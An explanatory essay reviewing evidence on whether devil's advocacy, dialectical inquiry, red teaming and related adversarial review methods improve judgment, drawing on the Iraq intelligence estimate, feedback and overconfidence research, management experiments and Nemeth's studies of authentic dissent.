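# Does structured adversarial review improve judgment when outcomes cannot be checked?

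## What is structured adversarial review, and how could anyone tell that it improves judgment?

Structured adversarial review is any set procedure in which someone must argue against a conclusion, plan or analysis before an organisation accepts it. Armies, intelligence agencies, banks and companies use versions of it, such as devil's advocacy, red teaming and the pre-mortem, mostly when they cannot wait to see the outcome. These procedures are popular, but it is hard to establish whether they lead people to better conclusions or just to more objections and less confidence.

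In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress voted to authorise war that month. Its members could judge the estimate only by its reasoning, because United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and the search that found no chemical or biological stockpiles came after the invasion.

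Events eventually settled the Iraq question, but some conclusions will never get a useful test. If someone wrongly argues that a powerful AI system is safe to release, people may discover the mistake only when the system causes a disaster.

### The techniques

Devil's advocacy is probably the oldest form of structured adversarial review. An organisation assigns a person or group to criticise a proposal, and the critic does not have to suggest an alternative. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official argued against candidates for sainthood. Because the critic is playing a part, researchers contrast the method with authentic dissent, where the dissenter really holds the opposing view.

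Dialectical inquiry also requires a rival plan. Planners identify a proposal's assumptions, build a counter-plan on the opposite assumptions, and debate the two in front of the managers who will choose. Mason (1969) proposed the method in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. He held that any planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. He tried the method on strategic planning at the company RMK Abrasives. *Assumptional Analysis*, a later paper that aims to make the method more systematic, traces it to the systems theorist C. W. Churchman as well as to Mason. The clearest statement of its reasoning is in *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems*, which expresses mathematically the principle that a person understands an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate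 on it. Because this is a claim about how people learn, an experiment could show it to be false.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that intelligence services use to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses, scores how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. ACH doesn't require a second person to argue the opposing case, because the analyst must look for evidence against the favoured answer.

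The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Assuming failure is meant to make people with private doubts more willing to speak up.

Red teams come from military war games, in which a "red" side played the enemy. Some red teams now attack a system, such as a computer network or a chatbot, to see whether it breaks. Decision-support red teams instead challenge the assumptions and reasoning in a plan or an analysis. A team that breaks into a network knows at once that it was right about the weakness, but a team that calls a forecast naive may never learn whether it was right.

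Finally, in a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Courts have long worked this way, and AI safety researchers have proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them.

### Raising, judging and using objections

Each of these procedures can change a conclusion only if three steps happen. Someone must raise an objection, judge whether it is sound, and use it to revise the conclusion, though a different person may do each step.

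The Iraq estimate illustrates how the process can fail at different steps. The State Department's intelligence bureau put a written dissent in the document, arguing that the evidence was not enough to show that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. So officials raised good objections on the nuclear question, but the failure lay in judging and using them. No agency recorded a comparable dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so on that question the trouble started at the first step, raising objections.

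Some flaws are lost at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose reviewers spot four in five of the serious flaws in a set of plans, the people who hear them accept half of the sound objections, and managers act on half of what they accept. Then only one serious flaw in five leads to a change (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2), although the organisation could truthfully report that its reviewers find 80% of them. Unsound objections go through the same steps, and any that managers act on may make a good plan worse. Banking supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by informed, independent people with the standing to force changes, and the last step depends on that standing.

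### Testing a method meant for questions without answers

To say that a review improved the 2002 estimate, we would have to know whether the estimate was right and what the same analysts would have concluded without the review. We have since learned whether the estimate was right, but we will never know what the analysts would have concluded without the review. Experimenters can learn both by giving many people the same task, randomly assigning some of them to use the technique, and scoring everyone against ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenter knows.

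Testing whether adversarial review makes judgments more accurate requires a task with a correct answer, but organisations want these techniques for tasks where nobody has one. Researchers can use a puzzle or a historical case with the ending removed and hope that the result carries over, or they can keep a realistic problem and measure something other than correctness. Nearly all the evidence on adversarial review involves one of these compromises.

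*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) offers a useful way to think about whether test results carry over to real use. It separates the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they apply it, and calls the environment kind if the two match apart from random error and wicked if they differ systematically. Its examples are mostly about managers and investors, but someone who tests a technique on puzzles and then recommends it for strategic warnings is in the same position. A puzzle usually includes all the relevant facts, whereas the decisive fact in a strategic warning may be one that nobody has and that reviewers can't discover by arguing over the facts they do have.

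Only accuracy against ground truth directly measures whether people reached the right conclusion. But experimenters pick the questions, and their choice can produce a misleading result. Research on overconfidence has run into this problem. Early studies found a lot of overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people were 65 to 70% confident of being right when they were right about half the time. Much of the early work used two-choice questions of general knowledge, and later researchers suspected that experimenters had included too many questions with counterintuitive answers. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, report that overconfidence shrank greatly when other researchers drew the questions at random from a whole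 class of possible ones. It has not vanished from other kinds of task, however.

A test of adversarial review runs a similar risk. If every case in the test contains an error, a critic who objects to everything gets a perfect score. A fair test must also include sound arguments and measure both the hit rate (how often reviewers object to a flawed argument) and the false-alarm rate (how often they object to a sound one).

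Coherence, the agreement of a person's probabilities with one another, can be checked without knowing the outcome. An analyst who gives 70% and 60% to two hypotheses that can't both be true has made a mistake, regardless of the truth. A procedure that removes such mistakes makes a real improvement, but it may be a small one, because a person who gives 95% to a false hypothesis and 5% to the true one is still coherent.

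Many studies of planning ask raters to judge the quality of the resulting plans. Raters can tell whether a plan states its assumptions or overlooks an obvious competitor, but not whether it would have worked. They may also share the planners' blind spots, or favor a plan because it is longer and more elaborate. Mason's evidence has a similar limit. He cited the work at RMK Abrasives to support the method and its ability to reveal assumptions, but a manager can see the assumptions clearly and still choose badly among them.

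Counting objections is even easier, but it is the least informative measure. It captures only how many objections people raise, not how they judge or use them. A devil's advocate is assigned to object, so a higher count from one shows little more than that the participants followed their instructions.

Studies often report changes in confidence, and readers often mistake these changes for improvement. The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for stated probabilities. For each claim, it squares the difference between the probability a person gave and 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, then averages the results over many claims. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

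Suppose an analyst is 90% confident in each of ten claims, and after an adversarial review her average confidence is 70%. She accepts any claim in which she is more than 50% confident. The same 20-point drop can happen in very different situations.

| Situation | True claims | Confidence after review | Correct decisions, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident analyst comes to doubt everything equally | 6 of 10 | 70% on every claim | 6, then 6 | 0.33, then 0.25 |
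| Well-calibrated analyst comes to doubt everything equally | 9 of 10 | 70% on every claim | 9, then 9 | 0.09, then 0.13 |
| Overconfident analyst learns which claims are false | 6 of 10 | 90% on the true claims, 40% on the false | 6, then 10 | 0.33, then 0.07 |

The overconfident analyst who doubts everything equally has improved her calibration, the agreement between her stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. This helps, since she may now hedge or keep money in reserve, but she still believes the same four false claims. The analyst who was already well calibrated is now worse calibrated and has gained nothing. Only the analyst who learned which claims were false got what people generally expect from a review. An observer without ground truth sees confidence drop from 90% to 70% in all three cases and cannot tell them apart.

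### How much people learn from outcomes

Psychologists have studied outcome feedback, which means learning what actually happened, for well over half a century, and have found that it improves judgment less reliably than common sense would predict. If it worked reliably, we could easily get around this problem by relying on people with long track records and adopting the review techniques that experienced practitioners trust.

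The outcomes people see may be the wrong ones for testing their judgment. In their 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for detecting typhoid in its first stages. He felt his patients' tongues before making his forecast, and he was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Similarly, a personnel manager who hires only candidates with high test scores never sees how the rejected ones would have performed. If the people hired then receive excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. When reviewers stop a plan, nobody learns whether it would have failed, so the reviewers can count every cancellation as a mistake prevented.

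Outcomes can also mislead people by chance. In a cue-learning experiment, a person sees several indicators, predicts a number that depends on them only imperfectly, and then sees the true number, for perhaps 200 rounds. People can learn simple versions. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises a 1965 experiment in which 29 nurses worked with three cues and learned the correct answer after each prediction. Within 20 trials they were weighting the cues in the right order. Halfway through, the experimenters changed how much each cue mattered, and the nurses did not get the order right again until the third block of 20 trials. An organisation that makes two or three big strategic judgments a year will not see that many comparable cases in a generation.

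According to the literature that Niu and Harvey review, people given only the outcomes generally fail to learn tasks with more than two or three cues, or tasks where the relation between cues and answer is not a straight line, and in complex tasks they can end up performing worse. The best-known demonstration is a 1973 study by Hammond, Summers and Deane, which gave 30 undergraduates the result after every trial, information about how the task worked, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, the trial results were unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance.

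Researchers have disagreed about why. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer thought that people lack the mental equipment for probabilistic tasks. In 1965, Todd and Hammond had suggested instead that a person who learns that a forecast was too high still does not know which part of the reasoning to change. In their experiment with 72 undergraduates, students who could compare their own reliance on each cue with how much the cue really mattered did better than students who saw only the right answers, and adding the right answers to that comparison gave no further benefit. Niu and Harvey think the evidence favours Todd and Hammond, since people do learn faster from outcomes in tasks where the cues are advisers' estimates, and an outcome shows directly which adviser to trust less. Richer feedback does not always help, though. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports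 three experiments with a different kind of cue-learning task, in which additional feedback had often failed to help or had done harm. In these experiments, it worked if it helped people infer which way each cue pointed.

Part of the difficulty is that a result depends on both the quality of the judgment and the severity of the scoring. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) points out that a student who gets a poor grade cannot easily separate how good the essay was from how severely the teacher marks. The experiments in the paper awarded points by the formula 500 − a(Q − D)², where Q is the person's answer, D is the correct one and a is the severity of the penalty. The same miss of 50 earns 475 points when a is 0.01 and loses 750 when a is 0.5. People did best under intermediate severity. The researchers proposed that very lenient scoring gives people little to learn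 from, while harsh scoring drives them to keep dropping strategies, including good ones.

Niu and Harvey's own experiments come closest to the distinction in the table above. Participants forecast inflation from real historical data for 20 countries, with the names removed, and some of them then saw the true figure. Those who saw it over-forecast less and became less overconfident, and both improvements lasted after the feedback stopped. Their overall error did not clearly fall. Feedback after every judgment made the forecasts more erratic, enough to cancel the gain from reduced bias. Measuring only bias, or only confidence, would have made the training look successful.

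Other studies of confidence have mixed results. Niu and Harvey conclude from their review that feedback tends to reduce misplaced confidence when the questions are related, such as a series about causes of death, and to have no effect when they are unrelated items of general knowledge. Benson and Önkal had people forecast 55 college football games a week for four weeks and gave them their results before each new round. Bias in their confidence fell, but their average probability score got worse. The study had no group that went without feedback, so it cannot show what caused either change. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes a study that did have such a group. The 34 residents who received feedback were no better calibrated overall than the 35 who did not. An exploratory analysis found that feedback made residents more underconfident about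 cases they had diagnosed correctly and had no detectable effect on their confidence in cases they had got wrong.

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) found that tournament chess players overestimated their own skill, even though accurate self-assessment should be easy for them. Each player has a public numerical rating that changes with results against opponents of known strength. The paper reports a preregistered survey experiment and a replication with 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. The players put their ability 89 Elo points above their actual rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player with an edge of d points expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so an 89-point edge means expecting about 0.63 against an equally rated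 opponent instead of 0.5. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% of players thought their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as thought it too high.

A player who is improving quickly may have good reason to think that their rating lags behind their skill. But when Heck and colleagues checked a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. Santos-Pinto (2022) also found that entrants in real poker and chess tournaments overestimated their relative performance.

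It is debatable how far the chess result generalizes. In *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Heck suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that overconfidence may be a core part of human psychology, but in his own data the top-rated players were well calibrated and the lowest-rated were furthest off. The study had no comparison group of players who never saw a rating, so it cannot show how much ratings reduced overconfidence. The players were also judging themselves, and vanity distorts self-assessment. People might assess a stranger's plan more accurately, though those who assess plans in organisations usually have their own interests at stake.

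Long experience does not obviously help either. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) found that older people were more certain that they knew the truth, at least when they stated their certainty as probabilities, and suggest that a lifetime of experience may raise confidence without improving calibration. This is a reason for caution about the testimony of people who have used a review technique for years. A facilitator who has run a hundred pre-mortems has rarely seen the same plan go ahead without one. To learn whether the exercise works, the facilitator would need recorded outcomes for those plans and for similar plans that skipped it.

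## Do devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry lead to better decisions than agreement or plain expert advice?

From the late 1970s, management researchers ran experiments comparing groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with similar groups that used neither, a comparison that facilitators in companies can rarely make. Devil's advocacy usually did better than a single expert's plan, and groups that used either method usually did better than groups that talked until they agreed. But the evidence that they beat agreement comes largely from judges' ratings of written recommendations for business cases with no known right answer. Results are less consistent in experiments where the researchers knew the right answers, and participants in those experiments may have seen the answers as they went along.

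### How the experiments ran the methods

Mason's 1969 trial at RMK Abrasives set the pattern for later research. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992), a doctoral dissertation, describes a company whose senior executives were split into two camps with nearly opposite views of how to run it. A deadline was close, so nobody could test either side's assumptions. Mason presented a plan and a counter-plan himself, and showed that each of the company's ordinary figures, such as profit and return on investment, could support either one. The executives, who had thought they were arguing over the figures, wrote a new plan after watching the debate.

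Ian Mitroff, who became Mason's main collaborator, worked with James Emshoff to turn this into a four-step procedure:

1. The managers work back from each existing strategy to the assumptions it depends on.
2. They negate those assumptions and look at the same data again, to see whether a different strategy would follow.
3. They pool all the assumptions, rate each for importance and certainty, and settle on a list they can accept.
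4. They build a strategy from that list.

The field studies generally reported that managers found these methods useful, but they had no comparison groups. Mason and Mitroff said that their studies often began at companies disillusioned with their usual planning methods. A company at a low point may well improve with any new method.

Two other management researchers, Richard Cosier and Charles Schwenk, thought controlled experiments were needed, and they reduced the procedure to material one person could read, with no debate. In the expert condition, each participant got a single plan. In the devil's advocacy condition, they got the same sort of plan with a critique, and in the dialectical condition, they got a plan and a counter-plan.

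David Schweiger and his colleagues restored debate between group members by splitting groups in half for devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In devil's advocacy, one half wrote recommendations and the assumptions behind them, the other half criticised both, and the first half revised until everyone could accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the second half wrote counter-recommendations from opposite assumptions, and the halves debated until they agreed on assumptions and then on a recommendation. Consensus groups sought a decision all members could accept, without assigned critics.

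In the reading version, participants only had to judge and use objections that Cosier and Schwenk had written. Schweiger's groups also had to raise the objections themselves, which is closer to what an organisation asks of its reviewers.

Dialectical inquiry also takes more work than devil's advocacy because it requires a counter-plan. Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, argued that if the benefit comes from exposing assumptions, a critique alone might provide it.

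### Tasks with a right answer

The prediction experiments used the kind of cue-learning task that the nurses faced in 1965. The experimenter generates the number to be predicted from the indicators, by a rule such as

Y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e

where the x's are the indicators, the b's are their weights and e is random noise. The experimenter chooses the weights and the amount of noise, so there is a best possible prediction, and anyone's shortfall from it can be measured. If noise makes up 40% of the variation in Y, even a person who weights every cue perfectly will account for only 60% of it.

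In a 1978 study by Cosier and colleagues, 84 MBA students made three sets of predictions with the help of advice designed either to conflict sharply or to largely agree. The students rated the conflicting advice as more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate. Without the right answers, the experimenters would have had only the students' ratings and could easily have concluded that the conflict had helped.

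Their second study produced the best early result for devil's advocacy. In it, 108 undergraduates each ran a small simulated shop that sold two products, making eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. Each student worked in one of three markets with different hidden rules. After the second round, the experimenters gave some students an expert's plan, some a plan and critique, some a plan and counter-plan, and some nothing, and they scored everyone on profit in dollars. Students with the plan and critique earned more than those with the expert's plan or the plan and counter-plan in all three markets, and more than those without advice in two of the three. If the experimenters divided the students evenly, each combination of advice and market had only nine people, so the agreement across markets is more persuasive than any single comparison.

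Schwenk and Cosier (1980) then had 96 undergraduates predict companies' price/earnings ratios from three ratios for liquidity, inventory turnover and debt. They concluded in favour of devil's advocacy. They thought people given two contradictory plans tend to choose between them, while people given a plan and a critique go back to the data. Schwenk ran a similar experiment in 1982 and added a group that got both a critique and a counter-plan. That group and the devil's advocacy group did better than the group given a plan and a counter-plan and the group given only an expert's plan.

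Michael Chanin and H. J. Shapiro replied that Cosier and Schwenk had never tested dialectical inquiry, because two written documents are not a debate, and a real debate includes criticism of each plan. They said that by adding a critique to the counter-plan, Schwenk had only recreated the existing method. Their complaint about the label is fair, and it changes the reading of the 1982 result, because the combined condition, which did well, was the closest to what Mason had in mind. The results also suggest that the critique produced the benefit, since in these experiments it did well with or without a counter-plan, while a counter-plan without a critique did poorly.

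Another weakness is that people in the expert condition got one document while people in the devil's advocacy condition got two, so the second group had more information as well as more conflict. The experimenters also wrote the expert's plan, and the worse they made it, the more a critique could help.

Other experiments found no clear winner. In *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance*, Cosier (1980) compared the two methods in three decision-making contexts and found no significant difference overall. The context appeared to matter a good deal for dialectical inquiry, as did the order in which people encountered the contexts. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order of presentation affected the results. They concluded that the earlier findings were equivocal and that researchers should question how the prediction experiments had set up both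 methods. If order affects the results, part of a technique's apparent benefit could come from when people encountered it.

It also matters whether these participants learned the right answer after each trial, which Simko does not say. Experimenters who use cue-learning tasks normally show the correct value every time, and players of a shop simulation would normally see their sales. If Cosier and Schwenk followed that practice, their experiments show that a critique helps people who also receive outcome feedback. They suggested that a critique helps because it makes people more likely to form assumptions from data in the environment instead of accepting those in the plan. Someone who never sees an outcome has much less of that data, so a critique may help them less.

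Mitroff doubted that experiments on "naive subjects" choosing among fixed alternatives could test dialectical inquiry, which he and Mason saw as a learning process in which people with a stake in the problem invent new options. Cosier responded by asking where medicine would be if it had dismissed all research that did not involve real subjects in real settings. Mitroff later suggested that dialectical inquiry might be best for uncovering new alternatives and experiments best for choosing among them. If so, the proven contribution of dialectical inquiry would be limited to raising possibilities, and managers would need another way to choose among them.

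Business games were an attempt to satisfy both sides by having teams make complicated decisions that a computer can score. Each team runs a simulated company for several simulated years, competes with other teams, and gets a report at the end of each year. Simko ran three such experiments, with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and measured return on investment, unit costs, and spending on plant and research. Teams that used dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus teams. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports experiments with business undergraduates and experienced managers in a game of this type. Dialectical inquiry left companies better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus did.

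These results favour the method that performed worst in the shop simulation, perhaps because the teams really debated. The teams still received outcome feedback, because each annual report showed them how their last decisions had worked out. Being well placed for the long term is also a looser standard than profit, because the researcher must decide which investments would have paid off had the game continued.

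### Business cases scored by judges

Cosier and Aplin (1980) mailed planners at the United Way of America, a charity network, a business case about a company in difficulty and asked what it should do. Each planner also received a committee's report containing an expert's plan, a plan and critique, or a plan and counter-plan (the dialectical condition). Judges then rated the plans that the planners sent back. Plans from the dialectical condition had the most consistently low ratings, and the judges complained of "an excessive lack of risk-taking". Simko finds this unsurprising, since each planner worked alone and had nobody to argue with. The complaint also shows that the ratings reflected the judges' own preference for risk, and nobody knows whether the cautious plans would have done worse.

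In the Schweiger studies, groups could argue. In the first, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) assigned groups of MBA students to dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Judges who taught or researched management rated each group's recommendations and written assumptions. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups got higher ratings than the consensus groups on both. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions. However, students in the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept their group's decision.

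MBA students who meet for an experiment are poor stand-ins for a management team. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) partly meets that objection by studying fast-advancing middle managers who used the methods more than once. Again, groups using either conflict method made decisions that were rated significantly higher than those of consensus groups. Members of the conflict groups also reported more rethinking of their own assumptions and recommendations, and less acceptance of the group's decision. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did not differ. Practice with the three methods raised the ratings, encouraged more critical re-evaluation, improved members' reactions and shortened the time to a decision, so at least some of the unpleasantness seems to fade.

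Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared what groups produced with what their members could do, to find where the advantage came from. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both yielded recommendations and assumptions of significantly higher rated quality than the average member's. According to Simko, they also beat the best member's. Consensus groups did neither. A group can beat its average member by finding its best member and copying that person's answer, yet the consensus groups showed no significant gain. The two conflict methods may therefore owe part of their success to being compared with a weak alternative. The study doesn't show how they would compare with a leader who collected everyone's written analysis before the meeting and chose the best.

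*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared the two methods with expert advice, in groups that met face to face and groups that worked through computers. Devil's advocacy groups developed and considered more alternative solutions to the case and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. Computer groups considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups and were more satisfied with the process, but they were no more satisfied with the decision and needed more rounds of voting to agree.

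Lower acceptance matters because managers who never accepted a plan may carry it out half-heartedly. But a group that has just heard the best case against its plan perhaps should be less sure of it. Whether the lower acceptance was a drawback or a sensible response depends on how good the plans were, which the ratings can't show.

The bad feeling does not seem inevitable. Simko tried a variant in which the two halves of a group swapped positions and argued for each other's recommendations. These groups performed about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry and perceived significantly less conflict. In *The Boundaries Extended*, participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with devil's advocacy or consensus, the reverse of the earlier findings. Players of a business game can see their company do well, which may make up for an uncomfortable argument.

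One of Cosier and Schwenk's own experiments goes against the general pattern of results. In *Effects of Consensus and Devil's Advocacy in Strategic Decision-Making* (1993), groups in high agreement performed better. Devil's advocacy made members more critical of ideas and less eager to work together again. More criticism therefore did not go with better performance, which is a reason to doubt that critical discussion is evidence of a good decision. Agreement could help a group by leaving more time to work out the details of a plan. It can also result from a good answer, since people who each recognise a strong option will tend to agree on it.

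A survival exercise suggests the opposite. Business-school students chose which of 15 items to save after a plane crash in the desert, and the experimenters scored their choices against those of survival experts. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, groups that began with more dissent chose well almost twice as often as the others. The experts' list is a firmer standard than a rating of a business plan, though it is still opinion. The dissent apparently came from members' own first choices, whereas a devil's advocate is assigned to criticize. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that genuine disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information.

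### Adding up the studies

By the mid-1980s, researchers were calling the results conflicting, as Schwenk did in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984). Small experiments are likely to conflict somewhat even if a technique always has the same effect. Suppose that devil's advocacy improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and that ten experiments test it with 25 people in each condition. Each experiment has less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so we would expect about eight of the ten to find none. A reviewer who counted how many experiments found a significant difference might conclude that the technique does nothing.

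A meta-analysis instead converts each result to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, and averages the results. In the example, the margin of error would be about ±0.55 for one experiment and about ±0.18 for the average of all ten. The range around the average would be about 0.12 to 0.48, which excludes zero.

In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) combined the results of a disputed set of strategic-management studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies, so the dispute was partly about how to combine results. He published another meta-analysis in 1990 on how both methods affect decision making. In 1995, Schwenk and Valacich described past research as showing that both methods improve group performance over expert advice,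 but in their own experiment that year they reported an advantage only for devil's advocacy.

Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't improve the underlying measures. A standardised difference of 0.3 could come from prediction errors, shop profits or a professor's marks, and an average of all three doesn't clearly show whether decisions will be right more often. Pooling also can't remove a flaw that most of the studies share, such as giving participants in the expert condition less to read.

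The most substantial recent review, Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), counts 52 studies since Mason's. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry and the experiments favour devil's advocacy, though results differed depending on whether participants argued or only read. Fjermestad suggests that leadership may help explain the split, because managers with authority took part in the field studies and nobody had that role in the experiments. A simpler explanation is that the field studies had no comparison groups, so almost any method managers liked would have looked effective.

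Most of the experiments in Fjermestad's bibliography date from before 2000, when researchers rarely registered their hypotheses and measures in advance. A study with several measures of success gave them several chances of finding an effect by luck. The Schweiger results are somewhat less likely than most to be due to chance, since the advantage over consensus appeared in both students and managers.

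### Does a higher rating mean a better decision?

The ranking of the methods changes with the way experimenters keep score.

| What the experimenters scored | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions | 84 MBA students | No significant gain from conflicting advice |
| Accuracy of predictions | Undergraduates, in Schwenk's 1982 experiment | Devil's advocacy better than expert advice or a plain counter-plan |
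| Profit in a simulated shop | 108 undergraduates | Devil's advocacy better than both in all three markets |
| Results in a business game | Undergraduates, MBA students and managers, in Simko's experiments | Dialectical inquiry better than consensus |
| Judges' ratings of individuals' plans | United Way planners | Dialectical inquiry rated lowest |
| Judges' ratings of groups' decisions | Middle managers, in the study by Schweiger and colleagues | Both conflict methods better than consensus, and equal to each other |

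Devil's advocacy has the better record against expert advice, including on tasks where nobody had to judge quality. The evidence that devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry beats consensus is weaker. In the experiments described here, the business games were the only tasks without judges that compared consensus with these methods, and teams in those games also learned how their decisions had turned out. The evidence that either method beats consensus on a question without feedback therefore comes from cases where judges rated the decisions.

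Those ratings are evidence of better decisions only if judges can tell which plans would work, which they probably can to some degree. None of the judged studies measured how well the ratings predict success, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that ratings correlate 0.3 with a plan's true merit, and that a technique raises ratings by half a standard deviation. The expected gain in merit would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 standard deviations. If you drew one plan from each condition at random, the reviewed plan would have the higher rating about 64% of the time, but it would be the better plan only about 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. That gain would be far smaller than the gain in ratings, but still worth having over many large decisions.

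Even that estimate assumes that the technique raised ratings by improving the plans, when it could have raised them in other ways. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both make groups write down their assumptions and defend them. The judges in the Schweiger studies graded those assumptions, so the practice alone should have helped the groups score higher. Ratings of the recommendations are less affected by this problem, but a recommendation that has been debated is likely to come with better answers to the obvious questions, and judges may reward those answers.

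Later reviews tend to obscure these steps. Fjermestad writes that Schweiger and colleagues' 1986 study, among others, demonstrated that the conflict methods can improve decision quality in organisations. In that study, MBA students analysed a company described on paper, and "quality" meant the judges' ratings of their write-ups. The study gives good evidence that people who have to argue produce analyses that experts prefer, and it would be surprising if this had nothing to do with being right. An organisation that adopts devil's advocacy because of this study should expect better-argued plans and, at least at first, less enthusiasm for them. Whether it will choose the right plan more often depends on how well its critics understand the problem, which the experimenters never varied in these studies.

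## Does it matter whether the challenger believes the objection?

Researchers asked for the criticism in those experiments, whether it came on paper or from half of the group. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, thinks this undermines devil's advocacy. She holds that someone who really disagrees makes others think more widely, even when that person is wrong, while people who face a role-player mostly rehearse the case for what they already believe. If she is right, an organisation that appoints a devil's advocate gets objections without much rethinking, and may become more confident in a bad plan.

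Nemeth argues in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* that a real dissenter shows courage and conviction, which makes listeners consider that they may be wrong. When someone is playing a part, she says, listeners can't tell how the words relate to the speaker's beliefs. They also can't win the argument, because the role-player won't change position however good the reply is. She makes the same point in an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, and adds that even a mistaken challenge frees people from the pressure of a unanimous majority.

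### The same words from a believer and a role-player

Challengers who believe their objections may also argue them better. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research in which assigned advocates struggled to argue points they did not hold and produced superficial objections. An experiment testing whether listeners discount objections from role-players therefore has to keep the words the same and change only what the listeners know about the speaker.

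Nemeth first did this in a study she began in 1998. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer about a personal injury case. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier testing that participants would choose a low figure, and all of them started below $150,000. The messages each participant saw were scripted. In one condition, all the others seemed to agree with the participant. In the other two, one of the others argued for high compensation, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

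People who faced the real dissenter wrote down more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or other people's comments, and their thoughts covered both sides. People who faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original position than those who faced the dissenter, although both groups had read identical arguments.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more sincere devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem on screen for eight rounds, and in every condition with a challenger, an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections. In one condition she played a real dissenter. In the other three she played a devil's advocate, and participants knew that she privately agreed with her objections, knew that she disagreed with them, or did not know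 what she thought. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the real dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates, whose results did not differ from one another.

Once the experimenter had assigned the accomplice the role of devil's advocate, participants who knew that she believed her objections benefited no more from them than those who knew she was pretending. A manager who makes the office sceptic the official devil's advocate may therefore cancel the effect of the scepticism.

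One of Nemeth's own examples fits poorly with this result. The Catholic Church abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Nemeth counts this as authentic dissent and suspects that it led to better scrutiny, though the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. But Hitchens, like the sincere accomplice, spoke because he was asked to. Perhaps it matters that he had attacked her in public long before that. The experiments don't settle how an organisation can invite a real opponent without making the objection a performance.

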